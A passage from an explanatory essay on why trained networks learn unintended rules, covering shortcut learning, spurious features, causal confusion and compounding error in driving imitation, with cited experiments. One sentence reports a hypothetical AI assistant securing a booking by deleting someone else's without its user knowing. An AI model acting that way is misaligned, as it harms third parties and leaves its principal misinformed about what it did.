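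A driving test may also fail to separate rules simply because it uses the same streets as the training drives. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compared versions of the same planners trained with and without that overlap. For one planner, DiffusionDrive, the overlap raised the score by about 7 points at test places that also had a training drive, but by less than 1 point elsewhere. A planner can pass such a test with the rule "do what drivers did at this junction" as easily as with "follow the layout of the road", but only the second rule works in a new town.

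### Whether varied data removes the rival rules

When many rules score equally well, the natural remedy is to collect more varied data until their scores differ. In the toy example, a flat brick and an inflated bag were enough to exclude every rule based on height.

Good experimental evidence supports this reply. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. "The dog can chase the cat that can't swim" becomes "Can the dog chase the cat that can't swim?" whether the rule is to move the first auxiliary verb or the one in the main clause. The rules give different results for "The dog that can't swim can run", where moving the first auxiliary produces nonsense. The training questions never included such a case.

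The researchers then added statements that the model only had to repeat. When none of the additions had a clause inside the subject, as in the sentence about the cat, none of the 50 seeds learned the correct rule. When every addition had such a clause, as in "The dog that can't swim can run", most seeds learned it. Every seed scored 100 per cent on familiar questions in both cases. The sentences that helped never appeared as questions, so they changed the learned rule without directly contradicting the rival one.

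Mixing the two kinds of examples made the outcome less predictable. Some runs settled on the correct rule and scored 100 per cent on the cases that distinguish the two rules. Others settled on the wrong rule and scored zero, and some kept switching between the two during training. An engineer who adds a few helpful examples to a large collection may therefore get different rules from different runs.

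Examples that separate the two rules must also be common enough to affect the average loss. Suppose one training example in a million is a flat brick, and a network following the height rule gives the correct label a probability of 0.01. The loss on the brick is 4.6, which adds only 0.0000046 to the average. If the harm rule needs larger weights, and these increase the weight-decay penalty by more than that, training will favour the height rule even though the brick contradicts it. Showing the brick a thousand times as often raises its contribution to 0.0046, but the network may then memorise bricks and still misclassify a lump of concrete.

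Varied training data does a lot to rule out rival rules that engineers have identified, but much less to rule out those they have not thought of.

### Whether large models converge

Another objection is that chance matters less as models grow, because large networks come to represent the world in similar ways. If so, the choice among rules might be less arbitrary.

Networks trained with different seeds often look alike. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four language models and found "an astonishing degree of universality" in their large-scale internal structure, with some smaller differences it could not explain. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training conditions. The gap between the best and worst seed averaged 0.061 on a learning score from 0 to 1, and half the gaps were 0.020 or less. The gaps tended to be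 larger where the models did poorly overall.

These comparisons cover broad structure and average accuracy, and networks that match on both can still disagree about particular inputs. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) hypothesizes that such disagreement follows patterns in the inputs, and reports that one network's representation can predict some of it. Networks could then agree on most inputs but systematically disagree on certain kinds, possibly including the edge cases that matter most for driving. Results from the BiT networks also suggest that size alone does not make networks agree, though these networks date from 2020 and are small by current standards.

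Pretraining the image-processing part of driving models on ImageNet can make the models vary less. In simulations from 2019, it reduced the variation from 23 to 4 per cent on empty streets, but only from 42 to 38 per cent in dense traffic.

Even if all networks converged on the same rule, that would remove only the effect of chance, and inductive bias could still lead them all to the wrong rule. Something close to this happened with the 50 language models trained without the helpful sentences, none of which learned the correct rule for questions. Similarly, if a thousand driving networks all learned "taller than 15 cm", they would all drive over the brick. Convergence would still help engineers, because a fault they found in one network would probably be present in the others. But training would single out the intended concept only if networks converged on human concepts in particular.

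### Whether useful rules and human concepts coincide

There is reason to expect that they often will. People use the concept of a solid object because it helps them predict what will happen, and a network that has to predict many things about the same world should benefit from something similar. As the number of tasks and objects grows, fewer accidental rules can handle them all, while a rule that follows the real structure of the world keeps working. On this view, rules that fit the data disagree less often than the toy example suggests.

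The most serious objection is that a billion rules may fit the examples, but most of them do not matter if training strongly favours those based on solidity, weight and motion. This helps to explain why trained systems work as well as they do on objects they have never encountered.

However, tracking real structure helps a rule in training only if that structure affects the training score. If neither the pictures nor the labels record the punctures that broken glass causes, representing sharpness does not improve a network's score. Height is also part of the real structure, and the height rule fits because height predicts harm well on ordinary roads.

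Human concepts also depend on what people care about. A network trained to predict damage to the vehicle could learn the physics perfectly and still let the vehicle run over squirrels, because hitting one does it little damage. The objection is therefore a reason to think an unintended rule is less likely for physical properties that the sensors and labels capture, but it applies much less to harm that they leave out or that depends on human values.

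### How people learn from finite examples

People also learn from a limited number of examples that fit many rules, yet children still learn what is dangerous. A learner can therefore acquire the right concept from limited examples, but the examples are not enough by themselves, so something else must make people's concepts agree.

*On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020) reports on a workshop of researchers from several fields. One suggestion there was that people are born with, or soon develop, a basic grasp of objects, causes and other minds. This grasp is an inductive bias that people share, so when a parent points at a hot pan, the child is already inclined to divide the world up much as the parent does. A network does not share this bias with its designers by default, though they may be able to build or train some of it in. Mitchell describes the form that such biases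 take in living things, and how they develop, as largely open questions.

Children also receive unusually helpful examples. A developmental psychologist at the workshop pointed out that mothers exaggerate their speech when talking to babies, producing sounds close to the boundary between two speech sounds. Babies seem to pay more attention to these edge cases than to normal language and to generalise from them readily. A random sample of speech would contain fewer of them, just as a random sample of driving contains few flat bricks.

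Engineers can imitate this by collecting examples near the boundary of the concept, and a system that could request such examples would learn even more as people do. The human case therefore weakens any claim that an unintended rule is inevitable. It is less reassuring about a network trained on a fixed set of recordings, because such a network cannot investigate further, for example by picking up the paper bag to check whether there is a brick inside.

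## Features that predict the label without being the concept

A network trained on photographs of cows can score well by recognising grass, because most photographed cows are standing on it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such a rule a shortcut. A shortcut does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions, such as when the cow is on a beach.

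"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" defines shortcuts by sorting rules into nested sets. Of all possible rules, only some fit the training data. Some of those also pass a test drawn from the same distribution, and fewer still hold beyond it. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the test but fail beyond that distribution. In the paper's example, a network must distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so position alone predicts the label.

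| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same positions | New pictures, positions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Memorise every training picture | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Go by position | Works | Works | Fails |
| Go by shape | Works | Works | Works |

A small network trained on these pictures learned to classify them by position rather than by shape, which is the right feature only because people intended it. The network did no better than guessing once the positions changed. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, since the moons are smaller. That shortcut would still work if the positions changed and fail only if the sizes changed, so a test reveals a shortcut only if it changes the feature the shortcut relies on.

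### Overfitting, biased labels and adversarial examples

Overfitting, as when a network memorises its training photographs, shows up in an ordinary held-out test, but a shortcut does not.

A network trained on biased labels learns to reproduce their bias. Amazon developed a hiring tool that learned from earlier human decisions and came to prefer men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. Geirhos and colleagues treat this as shortcut learning, and the use of college names fits that description. But if the earlier decisions favoured men, even a rule that reproduced them perfectly would be unfair, and a test scored against similar decisions would not reveal the unfairness.

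An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network mislabel it, such as a photograph of a car with changes too small to see. A shortcut is a rule the network uses. The two are related because networks can use fine patterns that predict the label in ordinary photographs but are invisible to people, and the changes disturb those patterns. Geirhos and colleagues therefore consider adversarial examples at least partly a consequence of shortcuts. A shortcut can also fail without an attacker, as with the cow on the beach.

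### Animals in unfamiliar places

The cow example is an illustration in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial labelling service recognised cows in a pasture, but on a beach it missed them or gave no label more specific than "mammal". The example uses only three photographs, which don't establish much. The paper's experiment used wild animals in the American Southwest.

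Biologists photograph these animals with camera traps, which take a picture when something warm or moving passes. The cameras stay in one place, so the background hardly changes from one picture to the next. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on 13,553 pictures from ten locations, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those locations and on pictures from nine new ones.

| Input to the classifier | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
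|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Animal cropped out of the picture | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The mix of species was similar at both sets of locations, so it probably does not explain the difference in error rates. Cropping removed much of the background and cut that difference from 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that the background mattered. But even on the cropped pictures, the error rate at unfamiliar locations was more than double the rate at familiar ones, and lighting, viewpoint and camera type also varied between locations. The experiment is good evidence that unfamiliar places cause errors, but weaker evidence that the classifier was recognising backgrounds.

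Another famous example is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, to find out whether people would notice the problem. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were on a husky with snow and a wolf without it. Ten students trusted the classifier, and twelve suggested that it might be using the snow. After the researchers highlighted the parts of each picture that had produced the label, only three students trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

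The experiment therefore does not measure how often training produces such a classifier by accident. It does suggest that people with relevant training can miss a shortcut when looking at two failures.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested a classifier that nobody had deliberately made faulty. It distinguished online messages about Christianity from those about atheism, and could use clues such as authors' names and message headers. It scored 94.0 per cent on the ordinary test but only 57.3 per cent on websites about the same subjects, where guessing would give 50. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many of these clues, scored 88.6 per cent on the ordinary test and 69.0 on the websites, so anyone choosing by the ordinary test would have picked the version that did worse on the websites.

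The best-known story about shortcuts is probably a legend. In it, an army trains a network to find tanks in photographs, and the network seems to work perfectly until someone realises that the tanks were all photographed on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, searched for the source and found only versions that contradict each other. In some, the network detects the angle of the shadows or a difference in how the film was developed, and in others it has to distinguish American tanks from Russian ones. Branwen traces the story to a question that Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s, when he speculated about what an early network might have learned. The researchers on that project had constructed their data to avoid the problem. Branwen accepts that such biases in data are real but thinks the story exaggerates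 them.

### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

A better-documented case comes from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled "pneumonia", against about 1 per cent of those from NIH. The patients differed, and Mount Sinai's software also labelled cases positive more readily.

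Zech and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without, so guessing gives 0.5. In the pooled test set, about 73 per cent of such pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gets all of those pairs right. It ties on the roughly 25 per cent of pairs that come from a single source, which count half:

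0.73 + 0.25 / 2 ≈ 0.86

This matches the AUC of 0.861 that Zech and colleagues report for that rule. The network they trained on both sources reached 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays when each was tested separately. On X-rays from a third source in Indiana, it reached 0.815, higher than either network trained on a single source, so it had evidently learned something about pneumonia as well.

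To isolate the effect of the hospital, the researchers built five training sets that differed only in how they divided the pneumonia cases between the two hospitals. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the same two sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
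| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the familiar sources and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a shortcut.

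The metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray can reveal the hospital, and retellings often mention it. Covering the token would not have removed the shortcut, because other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the source, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify its source with at least 95 per cent certainty.

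Testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut too. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays with that diagnosis often show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to recognise the tubes. It might pass tests at many hospitals and still be useless in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated.

### Texture against shape

Texture may be a more general shortcut in the ImageNet photographs. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks chose one of 16 categories for each picture. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. ResNet-50 chose it 22.1 per cent of the time,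 and three other networks ranged from 17 to 43 per cent.

The researchers then trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Its share of shape answers rose to 81 per cent. The network could therefore use shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet rarely required it to. In a related test, a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the correct label in its top five predictions for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10 per cent of the repainted ones.

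In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute this conclusion. They point out that the texture covered the whole picture, including the background, which gave it an advantage over the shape. The texture also contained pieces of outline. Participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

In their own experiment, they weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture, or cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the squares. A coarse grid breaks up the overall shape, while a fine one also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel.

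| Viewer | Weights (millions) | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 squares shuffled | 6 × 6 squares shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | n/a | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 26 | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 26 | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| ViT | 87 | 92% | 93% | 64% |
| CLIP | 87 | 95% | 96% | 76% |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy after smoothing removed much of the texture, but only 28 per cent after the fine shuffling. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. By their own measures, however, smoothing left about 52 per cent of the texture, while fine shuffling left only about 18 per cent of the shape. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the squares. These differences make the comparison less decisive than the paper's title suggests.

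Comparing viewers within a column avoids this problem, because they all faced the same treatment. ResNet-50 with basic training lost more than people did from both smoothing and shuffling. It apparently depended more than people do on small details of either kind, so the term "texture bias" was too narrow. Both experiments indicate that training can change this dependence a great deal. The data matter too. Networks that Burgert and colleagues trained on satellite pictures relied more on texture, which is useful for recognising a field.

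### Why networks learn the easier feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested what happens when an easy feature and a difficult one predict the label equally well. Each of their pictures had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. After training, randomizing the digits lowered the network's accuracy to chance, while randomizing the photographs barely changed it.

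Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. One study measured simplicity in artificial data by the number of straight pieces needed to form the boundary between two classes. The bias could be strong enough to reduce accuracy. In one dataset, the networks relied on the simplest feature even though it could classify at most 95 per cent of examples correctly and the others could classify all of them.

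In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. Their own definition covers only networks with a single hidden layer, so it is still hard to say in advance which features of a real street are simple for a real network. The bias can also do harm without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that it can harm some groups even in balanced data if their examples are more complex for the network.

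A small calculation shows how an easy feature can crowd out another. Suppose a network has to recognise waterbirds, and its last step adds up two signals. The background signal is +3 for water and −3 for land. The bird signal is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. Training sets a weight for each:

score = background weight × background signal + bird weight × bird signal

Each example changes a weight in proportion to (1 − p) × signal, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Both weights start at zero, so p starts at 0.5. A waterbird on water then raises the background weight by 1.5 units and the bird weight by 0.5. If the background always matches the bird, the background weight stays three times as large as the bird weight throughout training.

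When p reaches 0.99, the push on the bird weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so the weight almost stops growing. The score is then about 4.6, with 4.14 from the background and 0.46 from the bird. For a waterbird on land, the score is −4.14 + 0.46 = −3.68, and the network gives "waterbird" a probability of about 2.5 per cent.

A network can learn one feature that predicts the label and fail to learn another that is also informative. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates it in a network with 500 hidden units. When the researchers shifted the training points slightly so that a straight line could separate the two classes, the network learned to use only one of two informative features. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this. Animals sometimes learn similarly.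 According to Geirhos and colleagues' 2020 article, an animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light may fail to learn a second signal that predicts the food equally well.

### When the right feature is only outweighed

In the calculation, the network has learned to use the bird, but the background has more influence on the output. If real networks are like this, engineers can correct them without starting again. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work which found that networks' deeper layers contain shape information that the final classification does not consistently use. Shah and colleagues' result is consistent with this, because they measured whether the photograph affected the output, and a network can hold information that does not affect its output.

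Researchers have tested this most often on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The background matches the bird in 95 per cent of the training pictures.

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

A rule that looks only at the background gets 95 per cent of these pictures right but misclassifies all 56 waterbirds on land. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

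Group-robust training minimizes the average loss in the worst group instead of the average loss over all pictures. Suppose the background rule gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 when the background matches and 0.05 when it does not. Its average loss is 0.16, but its loss in the worst group is 3.0. A rule based on the bird that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.80 has a loss of 0.22 in every group. Ordinary training would therefore select the background rule for its lower average loss, while group-robust training would select the bird rule because its worst-group loss is lower.

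Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced this method for neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), and raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from about 60 to about 85 per cent. They had to combine it with strong weight decay or stop training early, because a large network can otherwise memorise the 56 waterbirds on land. The training loss in every group then falls close to zero, and the new objective has almost nothing to correct.

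Retraining only the last layer takes less compute. Engineers train the network as usual, freeze everything except its last layer, and fit that layer again on a small set with equal numbers from all four groups. The background doesn't predict the label in this set, so the layer should give it less weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), used this method to raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from about 75 to about 93 per cent. This is strong evidence that the network had already learned to recognise the birds.

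Both methods, in these forms, require engineers to know the groups in advance. They have to suspect that the background is a problem and label it in at least a small set of pictures. For objects on a road, they would have to suspect that height is the problem and collect pictures of flat bricks and inflated bags. Last-layer retraining also cannot recover information that the earlier layers discarded. If training did not lead a network to represent the sharpness of glass, a new last layer may have no signal to use.

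### Shortcuts in larger models

Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that larger datasets alone would not remove shortcuts, because even a large collection of photographs shows most cows on grass. But Burgert and colleagues' results suggest that newer training has weakened the dependence on small details, since CLIP kept as much of its accuracy as people did after the fine shuffling.

Model size does not explain this improvement. The two versions of ResNet-50 are the same size, yet the one with modern training did much better. CLIP also did much better than ViT, which is the same size. CLIP learned from captions and from far more pictures than ImageNet contains, and the experiment can't separate these two effects. It also did not test whether CLIP relies on backgrounds.

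Recognising wildlife across regions is still difficult enough to need special methods, so *WildIng* (2026) tests a new model on Beery and colleagues' pictures and others from African savanna. Among the largest general-purpose models, Gemini appears to have confused a red balloon with a red traffic light, as one would expect if it used a rule based on colour and position. A single picture cannot establish that it uses such a rule. Testing this would require varying the colour and position separately.

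## What a system learns by imitating human drivers

A driving network can rely on shortcuts just as an image classifier can. It also has a problem that a classifier does not, because each action it takes changes what its sensors record next.

Most end-to-end driving systems begin with imitation learning, which trains a network to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, is supervised training with the driver's action as the label. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* writes the objective as

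θ* = arg min over θ of Σᵢ ℓ(π(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

For each recorded moment i, oᵢ is the sensor data, cᵢ is a navigation command such as "take the next right", and aᵢ is what the driver did. The policy π, a network with weights θ, turns the sensor data and the command into an action. The loss ℓ measures how far that action is from the driver's. Training adjusts the weights to make the total loss over all recorded moments as small as possible.

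The training loss measures how closely the network's path matches the driver's, and it has no term for harm. Suppose a driver moves a metre to the left while passing a bag. The recording contains the video and the path but not the driver's reason for moving, which may have been a pothole beside the bag. A network that reproduces the path gets the same low loss whether its output depends on the bag or the pothole.

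Some loss functions favour a path that no driver took. If half the drivers pass a metre to the left of a rock and the other half pass a metre to its right, the path with the lowest average squared distance from their paths goes straight over the rock. A network can avoid this by giving each possible position a probability and choosing the most likely one. ChauffeurNet, a research planner from Waymo, does this. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained it on about 60 days of continuous driving, which included no real collisions. Good drivers also seldom drift out of their lane, so recordings of them contain few examples of getting back into it.

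More recordings of the same kind may not help. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* found in simulator tests that extra demonstrations could make a network drive worse in unfamiliar conditions, and suggests that ordinary driving had crowded out rare reactions. That may not be the whole explanation, because Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, saw a similar but small effect in simulated robot arms even though their larger and smaller datasets came from the same distribution.

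### Braking because the brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks trained on the same recorded drives. One receives the whole view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same view with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings, but the first learns to brake when the light is on and drives badly. Treating an effect of braking as its cause in this way is known as causal confusion.

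The example is imaginary, but a rough calculation shows why recordings would not expose the error. Suppose the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, the camera takes ten pictures a second, and the light lags one picture behind the pedal. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong on only 2 of every 600 pictures, the first of each braking and the first after it, so it is right 99.7 per cent of the time. On the road, a car following this rule would never brake, because the light comes on only after the brake is pressed.

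The rule would also score about 99.7 per cent on a held-out test, since a human is still operating the pedal in those recordings. Unlike the cow classifier, which fails when the scenery changes, this rule fails on the same street in the same weather as soon as the network takes over from the driver.

De Haan and colleagues also showed networks the previous action, for instance as a small number in the corner of the screen in the video game Pong. These networks needed many more demonstrations to do as well as networks that did not see it, or never caught up. In Pong, the extra information reduced the network's error on held-out recordings but also reduced its score when it played.

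De Haan and colleagues cite similar results from an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that could see the car's past path predicted held-out driving better than one that could not. But when it drove the car, it covered little more than half the distance the other network did and averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with the other's 3.38. The collision counts varied widely, so they are weak evidence alone, but they agree with the other experiments. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, in which a network that sees past observations relies on the previous action.

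A system that learns by imitating drivers can stop the car and then fail to start it again. If a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light, a camera taking ten pictures a second records about 300 pictures, and the driver moves off in only one of them. The rule "stay still if the speed is zero" is almost always right, even though it ignores the light. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* calls this the inertia problem and reports it in simulation. The demonstrations came from a program that had full information about the scene and obeyed the traffic rules, so bad driving did not cause the problem. The researchers tried to reduce it by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the picture, which made the network less dependent on the speed reading.

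One could test whether the dashboard light causes braking by switching it on and seeing whether the driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues use the same idea. They train a network that can ignore any chosen set of inputs, then compare the resulting policies by letting them act or by asking an expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets, so the method is hard to apply to a raw picture with millions of pixels.

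### How small mistakes grow

Even a policy without causal confusion makes occasional mistakes, and these can take the car into situations that the recordings do not cover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the expected total cost when the learned policy drives for T steps, and J(π*) is the expert's. Each step costs at most 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy makes a mistake in a situation the expert would encounter.

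The square comes from the steps after a mistake. In the worst case, a mistake at the first step spoils all T steps, one at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. Adding these up gives at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

If a system makes ten decisions a second with an error rate of one in a thousand, and each mistake also spoils every later decision, it will average about 5 spoiled decisions in ten seconds of driving and about 20 in twenty seconds. If each mistake affected only its own decision, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

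Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, is to let the learned policy drive and have the expert say what to do in the situations it reaches. The engineers add these answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat. The performance gap between the policy and the expert can then grow roughly in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover quickly from any single mistake, as a driver can after drifting half a metre off line. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no method can avoid quadratic growth, even one that can query the expert. The two results are compatible because some mistakes, such as driving into deep floodwater, allow no recovery.

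More data does not necessarily stop mistakes from accumulating. Park and Levine gave simulated robot arms an unlimited stream of new demonstrations. Policies that chose a fresh action at every step failed almost completely on two tasks, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time worked much better. Fewer decisions may leave fewer chances for error, but Park and Levine cite a result that conflicts with this explanation. Copying the method in a car would be risky because, at the arms' rate of 50 actions a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 7 metres before it could respond to anything new.

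### ChauffeurNet's artificial mistakes

DAgger is awkward to use on public roads because a faulty policy has to get into a dangerous situation before anyone can label it. Bansal and colleagues instead created such situations artificially. ChauffeurNet works from an overhead drawing of the road that shows other road users as boxes, which makes it easy to move the car. They shifted the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original end point.

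ChauffeurNet hid the car's past path in half the training examples. Otherwise the network could learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down. When the network itself was driving, it would then never start to slow down, so it would never stop.

Some altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road, so the researchers added losses that penalized overlapping with other road users and leaving the road. They switched off the imitation loss in half the examples to give these penalties more effect.

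In 20 simulated departures from the lane, the version trained by plain imitation never recovered and the full version always did. When the car had to pass a parked vehicle, the full version collided in 10 per cent of trials, while every other version collided in about half. The researchers also removed the stop signs from 20 scenes to check whether the signs caused the car to stop, and it behaved correctly with and without them. Waymo used the network to drive a real car, though Bansal and colleagues acknowledged that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning.

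These improvements required an objective that human driving alone did not supply. The collision loss depends only on overlap between boxes, so it would penalise hitting an empty bag as much as hitting a pedestrian if the perception software drew both as moving objects, and would not penalise hitting a rock the software had missed.

### Good scores without a view of the road

The full version of ChauffeurNet drove far better than a network trained by plain imitation, but its planned paths matched ordinary recordings of human driving less closely. An open-loop test measures how closely a planned path matches the human's recorded path, and the next input comes from the recording regardless of what the network planned. In a closed-loop test, the network's own actions move the car, so its mistakes affect the situations it must handle next.

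*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) showed how misleading open-loop scores can be on nuScenes, a widely used collection of driving recordings. An earlier network had scored well using only the car's motion and past path. Li and colleagues removed the past path because a human driver had produced it, and gave their network, Ego-MLP, only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and navigation command. They compared it with two leading planners, UniAD and VAD.

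| Planner | Cameras | Average distance from the human path (m) | Planned paths that hit a kerb (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | No | 0.83 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP | No | 0.35 | 2.93 |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 | 2.47 |
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 | 1.59 |
| UniAD without the car's own motion | Yes | 1.03 | 1.93 |

Ego-MLP came slightly closer to the human paths than either leading planner, mainly because 73.9 per cent of nuScenes is straight driving. The last version of UniAD was almost three times as far from the human paths as Ego-MLP but hit the kerb less often. When Li and colleagues replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones, its perception failed completely but its planned paths barely changed. Its paths became absurd when they set its speed input to 100 metres per second.

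Newer planners still have this problem. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) warns that open-loop accuracy does not ensure reliable driving, and cites planners that score well on recordings but collide in interactive tests.

### When the model of the driver is wrong

Instead of copying drivers' actions, a system could infer what they want and plan accordingly. This is attractive because a car's objective is hard to write down, as Anca Dragan (2024) explains in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. She found this while working at Waymo one day a week for six years. For example, crossing a double line is technically illegal in California but is sometimes the right thing to do.

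To infer what people want from what they do, a system needs a model of how the two are related. Suppose ten drivers encounter broken glass at night, and eight drive over it while two steer round it. Under one model, every driver sees the glass, and a driver who sees something avoids it 95 per cent of the time if it is harmful and 5 per cent of the time if it is harmless. Each driver who goes over the glass raises the odds that it is harmless by a factor of 19, and each one who avoids it lowers them by the same factor. If the odds start even, they end at 19⁶ to one, or about 47 million to one.

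Now suppose that 80 per cent of drivers drive over the glass because they do not see it. Steering round it is then much stronger evidence about harm than driving over it is. For the same ten drivers, a model that allows for this gives odds of about 70 to 1 that the glass is harmful.

Dragan's examples mostly concern AI assistants. A person may approve of a restaurant booking without knowing that the assistant got it by deleting someone else's. A harmful feature may also be absent from training, so the system never learns to avoid it. Other features, such as persuasion, are good only in small amounts. Edging forward at a busy junction might be a driving equivalent. Dragan recommends that systems remain uncertain about what people want. This helps when the data leave several possibilities open, but she says it does not correct systematically biased feedback. Drivers who miss the glass provide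 feedback that is biased in this way.

### Letting the network drive during training

Recent work addresses compounding error more directly by letting the network drive in a simulator during training. Most of it uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase a score called the reward. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the mismatch this training is meant to remove: imitation minimises error in situations the expert reached, but a car needs good results over a whole drive.

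In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz (2026) trained the same small network in several ways and tested it on nuPlan, a benchmark based on more than 1,500 hours of human driving. In a test where other cars react, the network scored 32.36 with behaviour cloning and 86.51 with closed-loop training. Closed-loop training also seems to have reduced causal confusion. Information about the car's own motion helped this network but lowered the score of a planner trained on recordings by nearly ten points.

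The reward at each step is

r = α₃ exp(−α₁δ/κ) + (1 − α₃) exp(−α₂|Δv|)

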